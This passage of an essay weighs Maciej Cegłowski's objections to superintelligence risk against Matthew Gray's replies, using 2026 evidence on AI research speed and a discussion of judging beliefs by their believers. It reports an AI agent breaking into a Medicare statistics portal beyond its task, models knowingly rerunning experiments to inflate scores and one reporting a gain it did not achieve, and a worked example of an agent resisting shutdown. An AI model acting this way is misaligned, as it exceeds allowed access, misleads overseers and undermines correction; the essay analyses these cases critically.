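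Cegłowski would discount such support because he suspects that very clever people are especially vulnerable to this idea. A defender of the middle view can answer that these supporters are specialists as well as clever, and that Alexander defers to specialists about the Bronze Age. That answer works only if AI researchers know about future minds roughly as archaeologists know about the past, and Cegłowski thinks nobody has that kind of knowledge yet.

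Gray agrees with the middle view that people should take some account of an idea's crankish appearance, but he says he no longer needs to give it much weight once he has heard the arguments. This difference matters little for people who can judge the arguments well, but most people have neither the time nor the training. On the middle view, they can remain doubtful without being irrational, and others can study the arguments and come away convinced. Those who are convinced should be honest about whether they understand the case themselves or are trusting someone who does. Two people could follow this advice carefully and still disagree, if one were more impressed by the experts and the other by the long record of failed prophecies.

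## The arguments on the merits: what a smarter machine could do, want and become

Eleven of Cegłowski's arguments address the merits of the case for superintelligence. Five concern what a very intelligent machine could do, two concern what it would want, three concern whether it could make itself more intelligent, and one concerns the incompetence of the people building it. Gray answered all eleven in January 2017, and nearly ten years of progress in AI have since provided evidence on several.

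### What intelligence can do

Cegłowski began with the meaning of "general intelligence". Depending on context, it can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of how people behave, fluency in language or the ability to predict the future. He was most suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a clever enough mind could imitate any less clever one, even if the two were built very differently. He argued that if people can define intelligence only by using themselves as the example, they don't know whether it is a quantity that a machine could keep increasing.

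Gray took this as a charge of equivocation, which means arguing that A implies B and B implies C, so A implies C, while using B in two different senses. He agreed that a lot of low-grade futurism does this, but he knew of no example in Bostrom, and he thought one could make the argument without the disputed word. People who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost every demanding mental task. Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, yet our ancestors built none of these, so the brain can't have evolved a separate part for each. Some problem-solving abilities must therefore be general. They help with planning and invention, which help to win conflicts.

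Gray is right that the danger doesn't depend on a definition. A machine that could plan, invent and persuade better than anyone alive would be dangerous whatever people called it. But his evidence that these abilities go together comes from humans, who all have much the same kind of brain. A machine with a different design might be a superb engineer and a poor judge of people, so Gray doesn't refute this part of Cegłowski's objection.

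Recent measurements support both of them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, avoids having to define intelligence by rating a model on the length of the programming tasks it can complete, as timed on human programmers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do tasks that take 12 hours. That is a 1,440-fold increase in a little over three years. Other abilities have lagged behind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that led its own index of capabilities.

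Cegłowski also doubted that intelligence belongs to individual minds. He gave the example of *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways, in which the Professor is one of the great minds of his time and can make a radio out of coconuts, but the group never manages to build a boat. If somebody stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, Cegłowski said, they would need centuries to make microchips again. He thought that what people call human intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation, and that "AI alarmism" overlooks this by imagining a single powerful mind.

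Gray thought the opposite, because computers can pool their abilities more easily than people can. He pictured a server farm with an Einstein on each circuit board and several villages of Einsteins in a single rack. Adding another would require only copying some code, not finding and training new talent. Each Einstein could share what it learned with the others almost at once, and they would all start with everything humanity has written down.

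The desert island is a poor comparison for a machine with an internet connection. Gray's reply rebuts the picture of the AI as a lone genius, but it does less to show that the machine could manage without people. Intel's designers would be helpless on the island because they would have no mines, factories or power stations, and a million copies of an AI would need these too. Until machines could run the whole supply chain, an AI that destroyed humanity would soon run out of spare parts. This is a reason to think a clever machine would need human cooperation for a long time, though it could pay for that cooperation.

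### Two cats and a health insurance portal

Cegłowski used two examples with cats to argue that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee getting one's way. In the first, Stephen Hawking can't talk his cat into a carrier. He stands for an AI on a server, which has no body and must rely on words. Cegłowski added that if the gap in intelligence were big enough, the AI might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like a cat. In the second, Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as "a burly, muscular fellow", stands for an AI with a robot body. To move an unwilling cat, he would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat could resist fairly well.

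Gray pointed out that someone with enough time could train the cat with rewards. His more serious answer was that humans, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, take jobs, and give in to blackmail, so a mind that can only send text has far more ways to influence a person than anyone has to influence a cat. He also doubted that a body matters much in a modern economy. A program with an internet connection can trade shares, open an email account, hire freelancers, make phone calls, rent more computers and copy its own code onto them. It could also pay someone on an odd-jobs site to do physical tasks, such as putting a cat in a carrier.

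Both men were guessing in 2016, but there is now a relevant case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using an AI agent, a model that can operate software as well as write text, to research medical spending. The agent was running internally, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare early on the morning of 19 June 2026. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

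OpenAI later told the agency in charge of the portal that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

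The breach refutes the claim, in Cegłowski's argument about Hawking's cat, that software needs a body or a human accomplice to do harm. Cegłowski said that an AI on a server "would have to talk to people to get what it wants", but this agent got its data without talking to anybody. The agent was not superhuman, though. It failed at the first institution it tried, and human intruders routinely exploit flaws of this kind. Breaking into a badly protected computer is also much easier than controlling a population that knows it is under attack, so the breach doesn't show how much harm a cleverer program could do.

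The argument from Einstein's cat is weaker still. A cat is hard to move because it doesn't understand offers, threats or explanations, and people understand all three. The example does show that intelligence can't guarantee success in a single short struggle, but Cegłowski's emu example also shows no more than that.

### What happened to the emus

In Cegłowski's telling, Australians decided in the 1930s to massacre their emus to help struggling farmers. They sent motorised army units with machine guns on fast pickup trucks. The emus avoided pitched battles, dispersed and won.

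The army's effort was much smaller than this suggests. The force consisted of a major, a sergeant and a gunner. Garner Gore (2016) reports in *Looking back* that they reached Campion in Western Australia on 2 November 1932 with two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. At least 20,000 emus had come in from the interior looking for water and were eating the wheat. Even if every round had killed a bird, at least half the emus would have survived.

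The soldiers killed about a dozen emus on the first day. Two days later they lay in wait by a dam for a flock of more than a thousand, but a gun jammed almost as soon as they opened fire. They once mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not keep up with the emus and the ride was too rough for anyone to shoot. The government recalled the men within a week, after they had fired about 2,500 rounds and killed 50 to 200 birds. A second attempt began a few days later and lasted until 10 December. The commander, Major Meredith, reported 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds for each bird, and at least one historian thinks he inflated the figure.

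Cegłowski ended the story there, but the farmers kept shooting. The government supplied them with ammunition, and Scientific American's *The Great Emu War* gives a toll of 57,034 emus in six months of 1934. That is about 2,200 a week, some twelve times the army's rate even by Meredith's figures. Garner Gore thinks the bounty on emus worked better than anything else, with about 284,700 killed in Western Australia between 1945 and 1960. But according to Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops*, the bounty too had little effect on emu numbers, and Australians now rely on fences, including one 1,200 kilometres long. Both accounts could be right, since farmers can kill many birds without reducing a population that breeds quickly and ranges over a continent. Scientific American estimates that Australia has between 600,000 and just over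 700,000 emus today, and the law protects them.

Gray replied, without addressing any of this, that repeated encounters favour the cleverer and more adaptable side. His first example was rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. His second was mosquitoes, which looked unbeatable until geneticists found a way to give males a gene that makes them father only sons. The sons pass the gene on, and the population eventually runs out of females. In Gray's view, human dominance over other species is incomplete but growing fast as knowledge accumulates, and something better than humans at science could extend its own dominance faster and further.

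The emus fit this pattern only partly. They beat three men with two guns and outlasted decades of bounty hunting, but no Australian government ever seriously tried to exterminate them. The farmers wanted to save their wheat, and once they had fences they could put up with emus on the other side. The emus of Tasmania, a separate subspecies, died out within about sixty years of European settlement, though there was no military campaign against them. The survival of the mainland emus now depends a good deal on what Australians want, which the emus cannot influence. A proponent of the AI risk argument would say that humans living alongside a superintelligence would be in the same position, and that everything would depend on the machine's goals.

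### What a machine would want

Cegłowski had two objections to the way Bostrom thinks about goals. One is to the orthogonality thesis, which allows a brilliant machine to have a trivial goal. He didn't "buy this argument at all". He said that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He cited the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which an inventor builds a robot to fetch butter. The robot asks what its purpose is and, on hearing the answer, stares at its hands in despair. He expected a machine meant to make paper clips to be distracted from its purpose in a similar way.

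Gray replied that a complicated mind can have a simple goal. A corporation that tries to maximise its net present value, the worth today of all its future profits, has a single aim, but it needs departments, plans and thousands of employees to pursue it. He then asked readers to imagine an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, judging each plan only by how many paperclips it expects the plan to produce.

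Gray gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose poetry has a 10% chance of charming a manufacturer into making 1,000 extra clips, and otherwise produces none. Its expected yield is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 clips. Suppose the factory has a 60% chance of working and would then make a million clips. Its expected yield is 600,000, so the agent builds the factory. A visitor then argues that poetry is a nobler use of the agent's mind. The agent may follow the argument perfectly and even improve on it, but nobility doesn't count toward its score, and poetry's expected yield is still 100 clips. The visitor could change the decision only by giving the agent reason to expect more clips from poetry or fewer from the factory.

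The same calculation shows how instrumental convergence works. Suppose half of the factory's 40% chance of failure comes from the possibility that somebody switches the agent off. If the agent can remove that possibility by giving up 5,000 clips, the factory's chance of success rises to 80% and its expected yield to 800,000, or 795,000 after subtracting the clips given up. The agent will therefore resist being switched off, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. The reasoning would be the same if its score counted theorems instead of paper clips.

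This answers Cegłowski if he meant that an intelligent machine can't have a simple goal. Gray's agent involves no contradiction, and the despairing robot is funny because the scriptwriters gave it a human wish for a meaningful life. But Cegłowski said only that complex minds are "likely" to have complex motivations, and an imaginary agent can't refute that, because Gray stipulated its single fixed score. Companies train today's language models on huge amounts of human writing and then adjust their behaviour. They don't program in a goal such as a paperclip count. Whether such systems come to resemble Gray's agent has to be tested by experiment.

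Complex motives would do little to protect people. Gray observed that complex or unstable goals need not be humane, and many people with rich inner lives have done terrible things. Cegłowski's objection is reassuring only if the machine's motives would be complex in a way that made it leave people alone.

An experiment at Epoch AI offers some evidence on real systems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a new way of training AI. When the models made little progress, they reran almost identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look better. Transcripts of their reasoning show that both recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores, but did it anyway. Both were sophisticated enough to do machine-learning research, yet they pursued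 a higher score at the expense of its purpose, much as Gray's agent would. They were not necessarily single-minded, though, as Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherence.

Cegłowski's other objection was that an AI might lack ambition. His example was a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but lie around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski said an AI might likewise use its "powers of hyperpersuasion" only to get people to bring it brownies.

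The roommate does prove that great intelligence can exist without ambition. Gray accepted this and even found it encouraging, because if humans are not maximisers, engineers may be able to build machines that aren't either. But he didn't expect companies to build such machines without being persuaded. Companies have reasons to want systems that solve more kinds of problems more quickly and reliably, and no comparable reason to want a perfect player of *World of Warcraft* that does nothing else. A company might also have to give up some profit, or fall behind a competitor, to make its system a little safer. Somebody would therefore have to define "a limited task" precisely and persuade companies to build machines that keep to one.

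This is a good reply because people choose which machines to keep. Nobody selected Cegłowski's roommate for his usefulness, but a company would discard an idle model and train another. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal is the kind of system that results. It had a modest research task and, as far as anyone knows, no further ambitions. When one institution kept it out, it broke into another because the data would help with the task. OpenAI discovered this in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, so the case isn't evidence of how often agents behave this way. It does show that an agent can do something dangerous just by pursuing a dull assignment too persistently.

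### Whether it could improve itself

A machine with a bad goal would be easier to manage if its abilities never grew beyond those its makers gave it. Cegłowski gave three reasons to think recursive self-improvement would be slow or impossible.

The first was about brain surgery. A sudden explosion of intelligence requires some feature of the AI that it can improve over and over, with each improvement making it better at improving itself. Cegłowski could not find the part of his own brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he was the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and the evidence suggested to him that artificial minds would be as well.

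Gray replied that this is an obvious way in which humans and machines might differ. A biologist who discovers a better design for a neuron can't install it in her own head. An AI that finds a quicker way to do the arithmetic in a neural network can rewrite its own software, restart and run faster, or copy its code to make a "child" with the improvement built in. Faster hardware would help it with larger problems of every kind, and a better learning algorithm would help it with every new subject. Gray admitted that there are limits, since all the computing power in the universe could not break a strong encryption key by trying every possibility.

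He was right to reject the comparison. Engineers have made neural networks far more capable since 2016 without finding any part responsible for a particular skill, because they can train a new network with better methods instead of operating on the old one. An AI could help them find those methods, and so help build its own replacement, without understanding its own wiring.

Cegłowski's second reason was childhood. Even the smartest human starts out helpless and needs years of contact with the world and other people. More intelligent animals take longer to grow up, so humans might have to look after a young superintelligence for decades. He accepted that a machine might develop faster than a child, but it would have to learn from events that take seconds or longer, and at first it would have only humans to learn from.

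Gray answered that machines can gather experience in parallel. He imagined a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years, for a total of 100,000 visits. By his estimate, Britain's National Health Service deals with that many people every 3.6 hours. That is about 243 million a year, and one person working at the doctor's rate would need nearly 50,000 years to see them all. A machine could learn from the records of all those visits in a single year.

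Gray's other example is less sound. He wrote that AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, had probably played about as many training games as Lee, although it was about two years old and Lee was 33. But DeepMind had the program play some 30 million games against itself to train just one of its parts. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. AlphaGo therefore learned much less from each game than a human does, as Cegłowski might have expected, and made up for it by playing much faster.

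A computer can learn Go quickly because it can play against itself as fast as its hardware allows. Medical records are a middle case, because a machine can read them quickly but can't go back and try a different treatment. Cegłowski's point still holds where the only way to learn is to do something and wait for the result. AI research is partly like this, since researchers must often wait for a training run to finish to find out whether an idea works.

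The third reason was the state of AI in 2016. Cegłowski saw no way for a machine to improve a neural network except by retraining it on more data. Gray's case for starting early did not depend on whether Cegłowski was right about this.

The computer scientist Cal Newport revived the argument in late 2025 in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he complained that people who warn of superintelligence never explain how anyone will build it. He compared them to a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without saying why anybody expects to clone one. He wrote that, when pressed, they say an AI slightly smarter than humans will build a smarter one, and so on. He called this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because nobody knew how to make current systems powerful enough to build new ones on their own, and the best coding models seemed to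 struggle with anything beyond simple demonstrations.

A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence replied under his essay. The researcher wrote that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and disagreed only about whether it would take five years or fifteen, people certainly should be giving talks about fences. Newport's remark about coding models became outdated. A few months later, by METR's estimate, the best of them could do programming tasks that take a person 12 hours. His claim that nobody had a system able to build its successor without help has held up better.

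### Twice as fast, with people still in the loop

Two investigations from the autumn of 2026 bear directly on this, and at first they seem to conflict. METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

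METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Its best estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

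Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The interviews and internal data also came from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking advanced, although METR accepted no payment from it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

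Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method on their own. Owen and Bye explain that the researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization as the comparison, a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The researchers gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours on graphics processors, without internet access, and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. This fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for its method slowing down training and excluded the gains from repeated runs, and even that 15% seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, though it reported one.

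Newer models came out while the researchers were finishing their write-up, and the training data for these models probably included the human technique. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any model by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they add that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

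These findings are compatible, because METR studied a company full of people using AI and Epoch studied AI working without people. A simple model shows how much the two situations can differ. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The research then takes 1 − *s* of the time it used to, so it goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. It goes twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times as fast if AI does 90%, and a hundred times as fast only if AI does 99%. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration METR found, it alone makes research about 1.7 times as fast, which in this model means it has taken over roughly 40% of the work.

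An intelligence explosion depends on what happens to the research that people still do. That work includes thinking of a new method, making it work and reporting honestly whether it did, and Epoch's models had trouble with all three. As long as people do even a tenth of the research at human speed, they limit how fast all of it can go. But the same arithmetic explains why risk proponents take a mere doubling in speed seriously. Going from automating 40% of the work to 50% adds little speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, so the most dangerous part would come late and might give little warning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's own tests of public models, that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

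Cegłowski was therefore wrong that a machine built on neural networks could improve itself only with more data. The technique that Epoch used as its benchmark improves a model by changing how it learns, and AI systems already help create the data that other systems train on. He was right that no machine in 2016 could redesign itself, and a closed loop of self-improvement without people still doesn't exist. No one has observed a doubling time closer to weeks than to years, which Gray named as one of his cruxes. Such a doubling would be hard to define exactly because a capability index has no natural unit of intelligence, so Cegłowski's complaint about woolly definitions still has some force here.

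### The webcam that still films

In his argument from "Slavic pessimism", Cegłowski doubted that people who can't build a secure webcam could give a machine flawless values, especially if they get only one chance. He cited Ethereum, a system for putting contracts into software, where somebody had recently exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Even code that experts have checked closely and used for years can contain crippling errors.

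The argument is very strong as an objection to the cure. Suppose that each time a machine redesigns itself, its values have a 99.9% chance of surviving intact. The chance that they are still intact is about 37% after 1,000 rounds (0.999 to the power of 1,000) and less than 1% after 5,000. No software team can promise anything like 99.9% for a system that complex, so a plan that relies on perfect values surviving thousands of redesigns is a bad one. Gray agreed, and called the argument "a good reason not to try to do that". His alternative of limited tasks and machines that accept correction also requires competent engineers, but a mistake need not be fatal if people can still correct the machine.

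The argument fails as an objection to the danger, and may even support the other side. Human incompetence would be reassuring if it also prevented people from building very capable machines, but a product can work well enough to sell and still be unsafe. The insecure webcam films well, so people put it in their bedrooms, where a stranger might want to break into it. Ethereum lost so much money because it worked well enough for people to trust it with their savings. If engineers are generally careless, we should expect powerful AI systems to have serious flaws, which is more or less what risk proponents fear.

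Both sides were careless in the Medicare breach. The Australian government was running a portal that carried out instructions from strangers, and OpenAI was running an agent without its usual safeguards. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, but waited nearly another month before telling anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

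The government made the breach public in September, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its agent had done little damage, but the people responsible for the portal had heard nothing about the breach for twelve weeks.

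## Fair evidence or genetic fallacy: judging a belief by its believers

Few people who hear about superintelligence can check the arguments about neural networks and self-improvement themselves. In the second half of his talk, Cegłowski suggested another way to judge the idea, by looking at the people who believe it. To his critics, this looks like the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from without showing that it is false.

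In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement illustrates the mistake with a belief about a cat. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether good eyesight or a blow to the head produced it. He also describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her poor motive doesn't make her position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign money instead, voters might admire her courage, but that wouldn't make her right.

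Logic textbooks differ over whether the fallacy includes arguments in a belief's favour. Klement points out that the usual explanation of the mistake applies to arguments for a belief as well as against it, because if a belief's origin has nothing to do with its truth, a good origin is as irrelevant as a bad one. Risk proponents also point to believers. Matthew Graves, a MIRI writer bylined as Matthew Gray, listed ten well-known AI researchers to show that the idea looks respectable. Anyone who says that the character of the believers can never count against AI risk can't use that list to support it either.

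### Explaining an error before finding one

In a 1941 essay that he later expanded, C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, called a version of the genetic fallacy "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Bulverist assumes that his opponent is wrong and then explains how he became so silly. In the passage reprinted by the blog Futility Closet (2023), Lewis compares a disputed belief to a sum, which can be checked only by working through it. He considers it useless to speculate about the wishes of the person who did the sum before checking it, but he allows anyone who has found a mistake to look for its psychological causes.

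A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another part of the essay, where Lewis says that all beliefs have causes but that some of these causes are reasons. The Bulverist assumes that he has reasons and that his opponent has only causes. Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives an example of a cause that is also a reason. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. His memory both explains and justifies this belief. If he believed it only because he had always wanted Tom to have a son, he would have no grounds for it. A critic who says "you just believe that because your colleagues do" therefore hasn't yet shown that the belief is unjustified, since the colleagues may have found out the truth.

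Some of Bostrom's defenders have accused Cegłowski of Bulverism for calling the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope" near the start of the talk. The remark does invite the audience to smile at the idea before hearing the case for it. But the talk mostly follows the order that Lewis recommended, with eleven arguments on the merits and then ten about the believers. Cegłowski departs from Lewis when he says that the culture around the idea should make people hesitate even if they find the arguments for it persuasive. Lewis would not allow that, because those people have not yet found anything wrong with the arguments.

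Lewis's rule is useful only to people who can check for themselves whether a belief is true. Most of the audience in Zagreb had no way of working out whether an intelligence explosion was likely.

### When the origin of a belief is evidence

Klement thinks textbooks go too far when they treat every argument from a belief's origin as a fallacy. If someone with excellent eyesight believes a cat is there because she sees it a few feet away in broad daylight, how she formed that belief is a very good reason to think it is true. Her eyesight is reliable, meaning it gives her true beliefs much more often than false ones.

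It is harder to argue that a belief is probably false because of where it came from. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Somebody who gets a belief from an eight-ball has no good reason to hold it, but the belief may still be true. A critic has to show that the belief came from a process Klement calls "anti-reliable", which produces far more false beliefs than true ones. He thinks such processes are rare. His examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions.

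A very detailed prediction like the astrologer's is likely to be false whoever makes it. Suppose someone asks a Magic 8 Ball whether a UFO will land in Greenland this century, and the answer is yes. That answer would have been just as likely if no UFO were coming, so it isn't evidence, and he should go back to what he thought before he asked. He will probably conclude that no UFO is coming, but only because of what he already knew about UFOs. Similarly, a critic who shows that people came to fear superintelligence for bad reasons has removed those reasons as support for the belief. Everyone must then go back to how likely the danger seemed without them, and Cegłowski and Graves would disagree about that too.

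Klement also discusses people who argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why anyone holds it. For example, someone might say that whole communities would not have accepted the story of Jesus unless it was based on a real life. A critic can fairly reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. This reply does not commit the genetic fallacy, because the believer brought up the belief's origin first. It weakens one argument for Christianity without showing that Christianity is false.

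The appeal to eminent AI researchers works in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton takes the danger seriously, and a proponent may say the best explanation is that he understands the technology and has noticed something real. Cegłowski asked whether very clever minds might be vulnerable to this idea. That rival explanation is a legitimate answer to the appeal to experts, although he would still have to show that it is the better one. It does not answer a proponent who argues from instrumental convergence without mentioning experts.

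### Resemblance, persuasion and harm

Cegłowski combined three claims that need different evidence. He said fear of superintelligence resembles other beliefs that turned out to be false. He suggested that the believers are so good at arguing that their success in convincing people means little. He also said the belief does harm by making people grandiose and manipulative and by distracting them from the poor.

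The harm doesn't directly affect whether the danger is real. A cancer diagnosis can make a patient miserable and ruin his marriage and still be correct. Graves makes the same point about Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody would decide how much to spend on nuclear security by asking whether Szilárd had an impressive temperament.

A belief's effects on its believers can matter indirectly, however. If believing in superintelligence brought people money or admiration, the belief would tend to spread whether or not it was true, and its popularity would be weaker evidence for it. The same would be true of a belief that attracted people by making them kinder, so this doesn't depend on the effects being harmful. Effects also matter to anyone deciding how to talk about the danger, or what to tell an impressionable young programmer. Cegłowski introduced this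 part of the talk as a set of reasons to be "leery of becoming an AI weenie". A person could take that advice about how to live and still think the machines were dangerous.

This leaves the resemblance and the persuasiveness as possible evidence about the danger itself. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each accompanies true claims compared with false ones.

### What a convincing case is worth

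Suppose, with invented figures, that a gullible listener hears a case for each of 10,000 strange claims. Only 100 are true, so each claim has a 1% chance of being true before anyone argues for it. He accepts 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, so he believes 90 true claims and 5,940 false ones. When he finds a case convincing, the chance that the claim is true is 90 in 6,030, or about 1.5%.

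A more discerning listener hears the same cases. She also accepts 90% of the true claims, but only 5% of the false ones, so she believes 90 true claims and 495 false ones. When a case convinces her, the chance that the claim is true is 90 in 585, or about 15%. This is ten times the gullible listener's figure, although both may feel equally certain. Most of the claims she believes are still false, because so few of the claims she heard were true.

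People can't tell from how certain they feel whether they are discerning listeners. They need a record of what they have believed, like Cegłowski's nights with the car radio or Scott Alexander's years with the crank historians. Even a good record may not carry over to other subjects, since someone who is hard to fool about software may be easy to fool about ancient Egypt. A very skilled speaker could also get many more false claims past a discerning listener than an ordinary speaker could.

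The gullible listener learns more when a case fails to convince him. He rejects 10 true claims and 3,960 false ones, so a rejected claim has only about a 0.25% chance of being true. A convincing case raises the chance by about half, while an unconvincing one cuts it to about a quarter of what it was. This makes Cegłowski's own reaction rather puzzling. He called himself "an incredibly persuadable person" but found the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly". If they failed to persuade even him, that would be fairly good evidence against them. But he also said that AI scenarios gave him the same feeling as the UFO stories, which suggests that they had partly persuaded him.

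Even for the gullible listener, a persuasive case slightly raises the chance that a claim is true, from 1% to 1.5%. It would lower the chance only if he accepted a larger share of false claims than of true ones, and Cegłowski would have to show this before anyone could treat a persuasive case as a warning sign. If the listener accepted 60% of true claims and 90% of false ones, a persuasive case would lower the chance from 1% to about 0.7%.

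This may happen in some subjects. A dull truth can spread if people can check it, but a falsehood that nobody can check spreads only if it is attractive, so the false claims that reach a listener might be unusually seductive. Cegłowski hints at something like this when he asks whether superintelligence is "just a memetic hazard", an idea that spreads by exploiting weaknesses in the people who hear it. He gives no evidence that it is one. Without such evidence, the reasonable response to a persuasive speaker on an unfamiliar subject is to leave one's opinion roughly unchanged.

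The same advice applies to the talk, which is funny, quick and full of memorable images. A gullible person who left the hall in Zagreb convinced that AI risk was nonsense was no more justified in his opinion than one who had just been convinced of the risk by reading Bostrom.

### Norman Borlaug and the two clowns

Graves applied the same test to the outside view. Many people have believed they could fly, and nearly all of them were wrong. But someone who bet against the Wright brothers because of this history would have lost. To bet correctly, they would have had to study physics and engineering instead of human error.

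Graves's other example is Norman Borlaug, the American plant scientist whose high-yielding wheat is often credited with saving a billion people from starvation. If Borlaug had predicted this at the start of his career, a critic could have answered that almost nobody in history could credibly say such a thing. Graves says this answer does nothing to distinguish Borlaug from the cranks, because the critic could have given it to any of them.

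An objection is useful if it works better against false claims than against true ones. Graves illustrates this with two imaginary clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. A heckler can insult either of them equally well, but "that implies 0 = 1" is a good objection only to the second, because subtracting 4 from both sides of 2 + 2 = 5 gives 0 = 1.

Graves is right that a critic can't distinguish Borlaug from a crank by the rarity of saving a billion lives, but that rarity does help the critic decide how much evidence to ask for. Suppose one in a million people who make such a prediction is right. The critic should then start by giving Borlaug about a one-in-a-million chance, and would reach even odds only after seeing evidence a million times more probable if he was right than if he was wrong. Enough record harvests might provide that evidence. It was therefore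 sensible to doubt Borlaug before the harvests, but a critic who saw them and kept repeating that nobody saves a billion lives would be making the mistake Graves describes.

The Wright brothers also show that a policy can be wrong in the most famous case and right on average. If a hundred inventors each announce a flying machine and one of them has built it, someone who bets a dollar at even odds against each of them wins 99 dollars and loses one. The policy is a disaster only if the one loss is larger than all the wins combined. Graves recognises this, saying that people can safely miss every "first" when experiments are cheap, but that doing so is a "fatal flaw" when they are not. His objection is therefore partly about how much harm a mistake would do. A risk proponent can admit that most predictions of catastrophe are false and still refuse to ignore them all.

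Some outside evidence also passes Graves's test. Rarity applies equally to everyone who promises to save a billion lives, but robes, a remote compound and a habit of speaking in unison are not equally common among sound and unsound forecasters. If groups like that are wrong more often than other people with surprising news, their appearance is evidence. Similarly, someone who couldn't add would be sensible to trust an accountant over a clown. Lewis and Graves both took their examples from arithmetic, where hardly anyone needs to judge the speaker.

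### Whether a good argument cancels a bad appearance

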